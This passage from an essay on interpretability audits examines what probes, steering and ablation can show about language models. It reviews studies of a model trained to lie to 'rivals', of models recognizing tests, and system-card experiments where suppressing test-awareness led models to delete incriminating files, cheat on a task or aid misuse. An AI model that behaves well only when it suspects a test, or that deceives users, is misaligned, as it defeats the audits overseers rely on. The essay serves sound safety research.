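This sets the component along $u$ to a value that an ordinary input produced, instead of zero or an arbitrarily large value. In the two-coordinate refusal network, exchanging $h_1$ between a harmless and a harmful request changes nothing, because both values are zero, while exchanging $h_2$ reverses both decisions. The resulting activation may still be one that no prompt produces, because its other components come from a different input.

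| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vector is sufficient | Effects on held-out inputs, including the share that moved the wrong way; controls with equal length and equal side effects |
| It changes the intended concept | Tests in which the concept and the answer label come apart, including questions the model already answers well |
| The model needs the direction | Ablation in several contexts, compared with random ablations, with coherent output |
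| No other direction controls the behaviour | A thorough search that finds no others; even this cannot prove uniqueness |
| The model normally uses the direction | A component that varies with the concept on unsteered inputs, and a change in behaviour when its natural values are exchanged |

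## What goes wrong in an audit that confuses the three claims?

An auditor who confuses the three claims may report that a model lacks a dangerous property when a probe has only stopped finding it, or that a developer can control the property when a probe has only detected it. The most overstated version of this reasoning uses a theorem about gradient descent to judge whether a model is safe. The table shows each step of that argument and the gap in it.

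| Step in the argument | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent maximizes margins. | This holds for linear classifiers on fixed, separable data. For deep networks, the margin theorems describe the whole list of weights, not a direction in any one layer. |
| So safety concepts are linear. | The proofs that training creates concept directions cover simplified models and the last activation. None of them covers deception or harmful intent. |
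| So a probe finds them. | Even if a concept has a direction, a probe may learn another property that has the same labels in the training examples. |
| So adding or removing the probe direction controls them. | Fitting a probe uses no information about what the later layers do with the activation. |
| So a clean result shows a safe model. | A clean result is informative only if the test would probably have flagged an unsafe model, and only about the concepts that someone thought to test. |

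People rarely state the whole chain, but many take its second step for granted. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis, with some papers belonging to several groups. The largest group, with 38 papers, assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear tool such as a probe or a steering vector. Only 4 papers support it with theory, 11 report examples that fit it, and 1 studies when it holds. Lee and colleagues note that the findings of the 38 papers still stand as observations about particular models and datasets. But the justification for the method is weaker, because evidence about gender in the last layer of one model is no reason to expect a direction for deception in the middle layers of another.

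The last step fails even when the test itself is sound. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive, and the test flags 60% of models that have this tendency and 5% of those that don't. After a clean result, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The 60% is also hard to estimate, because auditors have few models that they know to be deceptive.

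### Truth probes that reverse between contexts

A probe for truth could serve as a lie detector, since it might show that a model's activations contain the right answer when its output is false. If the probe fails on a model trained to deceive, an auditor may conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the probe can fail even when the truth is still perfectly readable from the activations.

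In Jayabahu's experiments, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that assigns letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a fixed letter. After training with rewards, a Gemma-2-9B model lied on every rival trial in the test.

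A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe failed because the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical whenever the user is an ally, so its training labels could not determine which of the two it would measure. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

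A small example shows how ordinary probe training can pick the wrong direction. Let $t$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the true bit, and let $p$ be the prescribed answer, coded the same way, so $p = t$ for an ally and $p = -t$ for a rival. Suppose the activation is $(t, 3p)$, which makes the answer more prominent than the truth. The ally activations are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, so a probe fitted only on ally trials has max-margin direction $(1, 3)$. On rival trials, this probe scores $-8$ when $t = 1$ and $+8$ when $t = -1$. It ranks every rival trial backwards, although the first coordinate still equals $t$. Fitting on both kinds of trial gives the direction $(1, 0)$, which ranks every trial correctly. If the activation were $(3t, p)$ instead, even a probe fitted only on ally trials would rank every rival trial correctly.

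In the reversing models that Jayabahu plots layer by layer, the ally-fitted probe still reached an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layers. The example predicts this if the answer becomes more prominent than the truth closer to the output. But reversal is not inevitable. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-fitted probe had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Fitting a new probe for each condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts, fitted a probe on ally trials under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the AUROC of probes refitted for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. An auditor who refits a probe after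 every stage of training could therefore report that the model has lost information about truth when only the probe has changed. Keeping the old probe is also risky, because training may move the information to a direction that the old probe doesn't read, so it is safer to report results from both probes.

The probe fitted on both contexts had labelled lies and about twice as many examples, so its advantage doesn't come only from separating truth from answer. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may read a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu cites other reports of truth probes that fall below chance, including an average AUROC of 0.376 after reinforcement learning, but doesn't claim to explain them. Despite these limits, a score of 0.006 can't show that information is absent, because reversing the probe's sign turns it into 0.994.

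### Reading and steering evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It threatens audits because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will still pass. Researchers have tried to read evaluation awareness from activations and to suppress it.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed and steered Llama-3.3-70B. They computed mean differences between activations for test and deployment contexts and used them as probes. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829 on a standard dataset. The one they chose for further work, because it generalized best, scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and classifiers based on the prompt's length or its special characters scored below 0.6, so those two shortcuts alone don't explain the result.

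Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to existing tests for deception. It classified 100% of prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94% in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% in a role-playing test and 37% in a fourth test. They infer that such tests already look artificial to models. The results support only the weaker conclusion that these prompts resemble the test prompts in the training data along one direction. Ordinary maths questions from real users also got test-like scores, and test-like prompts tended to have more formatting.

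For the steering experiment, they told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of this 43-point loss each intervention recovered. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5%. They also tried 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, and the best feature recovered 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

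So information about deployment changed the model's answers, but a push along the direction from which researchers could read that information did not. The pushes may have been too weak, since Nguyen and colleagues normalized the probe vectors and used strengths of at most 1. The feature results are also hard to interpret, because a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered up to 22%, nearly as much as the best feature, despite having no obvious connection to testing. Some of the recovery may therefore come from disrupting the instruction to underperform.

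### Steering in Anthropic's system cards

Developers now include similar experiments in system cards, the documents that report a model's test results at release. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes subtracting evaluation-awareness vectors from the model's activations during safety tests. Some vectors were sparse autoencoder features. Each of four others was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one that calls the scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

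The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test. Inhibiting any of the vectors made it mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some vectors and rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others, with a maximum of 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

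As a control, Anthropic perturbed the model along ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing less than perturbing the chosen features did, and it never caused a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the chosen features' effect doesn't come from disturbance alone. The control is weaker for the four prompt-difference vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not match. In one example from the card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test, but deleted them when Anthropic inhibited one of these vectors. Anthropic suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal, but also that the intervention may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

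The effect depended heavily on the test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent (one to a few cases) in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training also improved it in other ways. It acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although the prompts behind the four vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

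Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the features' activations weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among responses that did not mention testing. The prediction was weaker when Anthropic used only the activations on the prompt. This is some evidence that the features play a role in unsteered behaviour, though Anthropic says they explain only a small part of the variation.

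A feature for fake or suspicious content became more active on the invented scenarios during training, and inhibiting it increased misbehaviour. Anthropic infers that the feature's greater activity was probably part of the reason misbehaviour declined. This inference needs more support because it assumes that the feature's effect per unit of activity stayed roughly the same. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which made such explanations difficult. If a feature's activity doubles while its effect per unit falls to a fifth, its total effect falls by 60%, even though a monitor would show its activity rising. An auditor therefore has to repeat a steering test on the final model instead of relying on a result from an earlier version.

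Later cards report similar experiments with varying results. For Claude Opus 4.5, inhibition reduced mentions of testing but hardly changed the rate of misaligned behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in deployment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz says the second explanation should not be hard to test. One could check whether the vectors are also active on misuse requests from real users.

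Mowshowitz also notes that steering in Claude Opus 4.6 reduced spoken awareness of being tested much more than unspoken awareness. The Claude Opus 4.8 card reports that one control vector, which should have had no relevant meaning, reduced mentions of testing about as much as the real vectors did. A drop in such mentions is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has removed the awareness itself.

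The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in Claude Mythos Preview, inhibition again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Misalignment under inhibition stayed below that of two earlier, unsteered models. The summary also reports that Anthropic's measurements of the model's internals found awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is more reliable. That is right only if the measurements rarely miss awareness, because any missed cases are counted in the 71%.

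The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports more awareness of being tested. In the automated audit, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This criticism is fair, because without knowing that effect, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

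An auditor can also measure such an effect without vectors. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general use, then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Since only the prompt changes, the model is in a state that a real input can produce. But the result comes from a single task, and the line may work as a warning as well as information.

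Anthropic does not make the inflated argument. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment has eight main claims, and the alignment assessment supports only part of one. The report also lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. The steering experiments fit this modest role, since they can reveal that some good behaviour in tests is fragile but can't measure how often the model misbehaves in deployment.

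### Matching conclusions to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose sorting claims like these by their rung on Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung concerns association, whether two things occur together. The middle rung concerns intervention, whether changing one thing changes the other. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not establish a claim on the rung above.

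Their example is refusal. If activations at a layer predict refusal, an auditor can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since a concept represented in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and refusal. If changing those activations changes refusal, the auditor can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that the audit has located the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

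Whether a model would have deleted the files if it had not recognized a test is a question on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a precisely specified change to the activations, because anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again with that change. But nobody knows which change would remove only the recognition of a test. The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 raises the same difficulty. An investigator who gives a score of 6 is claiming that awareness shaped a particular choice, but reading the model's internals alone shows only an association.

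Joshi and colleagues add that evidence usually fits several explanations. They compare two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a dataset in which truth and the prescribed answer always agree can't distinguish between the two, and conversations with rivals provide the missing test.

They also cite a 2024 recommendation to test necessity as well as sufficiency, which for a direction in a model means ablating it as well as adding it.

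Even probing, adding and ablating together can mislead if the data are too narrow. Suppose a network refuses whenever $h_1 > 0.5$, while $h_2$ measures how formal a request is. In the auditor's dataset, every harmful request is formal and lies at $(1, 3)$, and every harmless one is informal and lies at $(0, 0)$. The mean difference, $(1, 3)$, detects the harmful requests in this dataset perfectly. Adding it causes refusal, and ablating its direction prevents refusal. But an informal harmful request at $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.9, -0.3)$ after ablation, so the network still refuses. Used as a detector, the same direction gives that request a score of 1 and a formal harmless request at $(0, 3)$ a score of 9. A necessity test therefore needs inputs in which the concept varies independently of the features likely to accompany it.

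Claims of removal need particular care, because checking with the original probe is circular. If $u$ is the probe direction, with length 1, then after ablation its reading is

$$u \cdot \big(h - (u \cdot h)u\big) = u \cdot h - u \cdot h = 0$$

for every input, whatever other traces of the property remain. The table gives the least evidence that would justify each of four common conclusions.

| Audit conclusion | Least evidence needed |
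|---|---|
| The monitor detects the property | Accuracy and false-alarm rate on new inputs from the intended context, including cases that separate the property from likely shortcuts |
| The model lacks the property | Failure of several kinds of newly fitted probe, across layers and token positions, with training data from the suspect context; success of the same methods on models known to have the property; behavioural tests that agree |
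| The property drives behaviour | Effects of both adding and ablating the direction, compared with matched controls; natural variation along the direction that also changes behaviour; tests in the contexts the conclusion covers |
| Training or ablation removed the property | Failure of new probes, including nonlinear ones, at the edited layer and later ones; no return of the behaviour under new prompts or after a little further training |

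The conclusion that a model lacks a property is the hardest to support. Even with all the evidence in the table, the auditor can only claim that the methods would probably have found the property if it resembled the known cases.

### Tools without a theory of representation

Some researchers would call these demands irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their measurable results rather than by whether they explain a model. Anthropic likewise calls its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. On this view, a probe that catches dangerous requests is useful even if nobody knows what it measures, and so is a steering vector that uncovers bad behaviour, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

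The reply is right about many uses. A monitor, such as the alarm for stalled robot tasks, only has to predict well. Steering can also serve as a search method. If inhibiting a vector makes a model delete evidence, the auditor has learned about a possible failure and can look for ordinary prompts that cause it. A false lead wastes some time, but that is less serious than a false assurance, which could put an unsafe model into use.

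The reply works less well when auditors must draw conclusions about conditions they can't reproduce. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal reasoning helps predict when success on a measurable substitute will carry over to the real target. The truth probe fitted on conversations with allies was flawless by every measure available within those conversations. A pragmatist who had only those conversations would have approved it, but outside them it would have ranked almost every lie the wrong way round. The pragmatist could have recognized the danger without a theory of representation, by noticing that two labels always matched in the available data.

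Judging a tool by its results also requires comparing it with simpler tools. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, adding a sentence to the prompt recovered more than three times as much hidden ability as the best steering vector.
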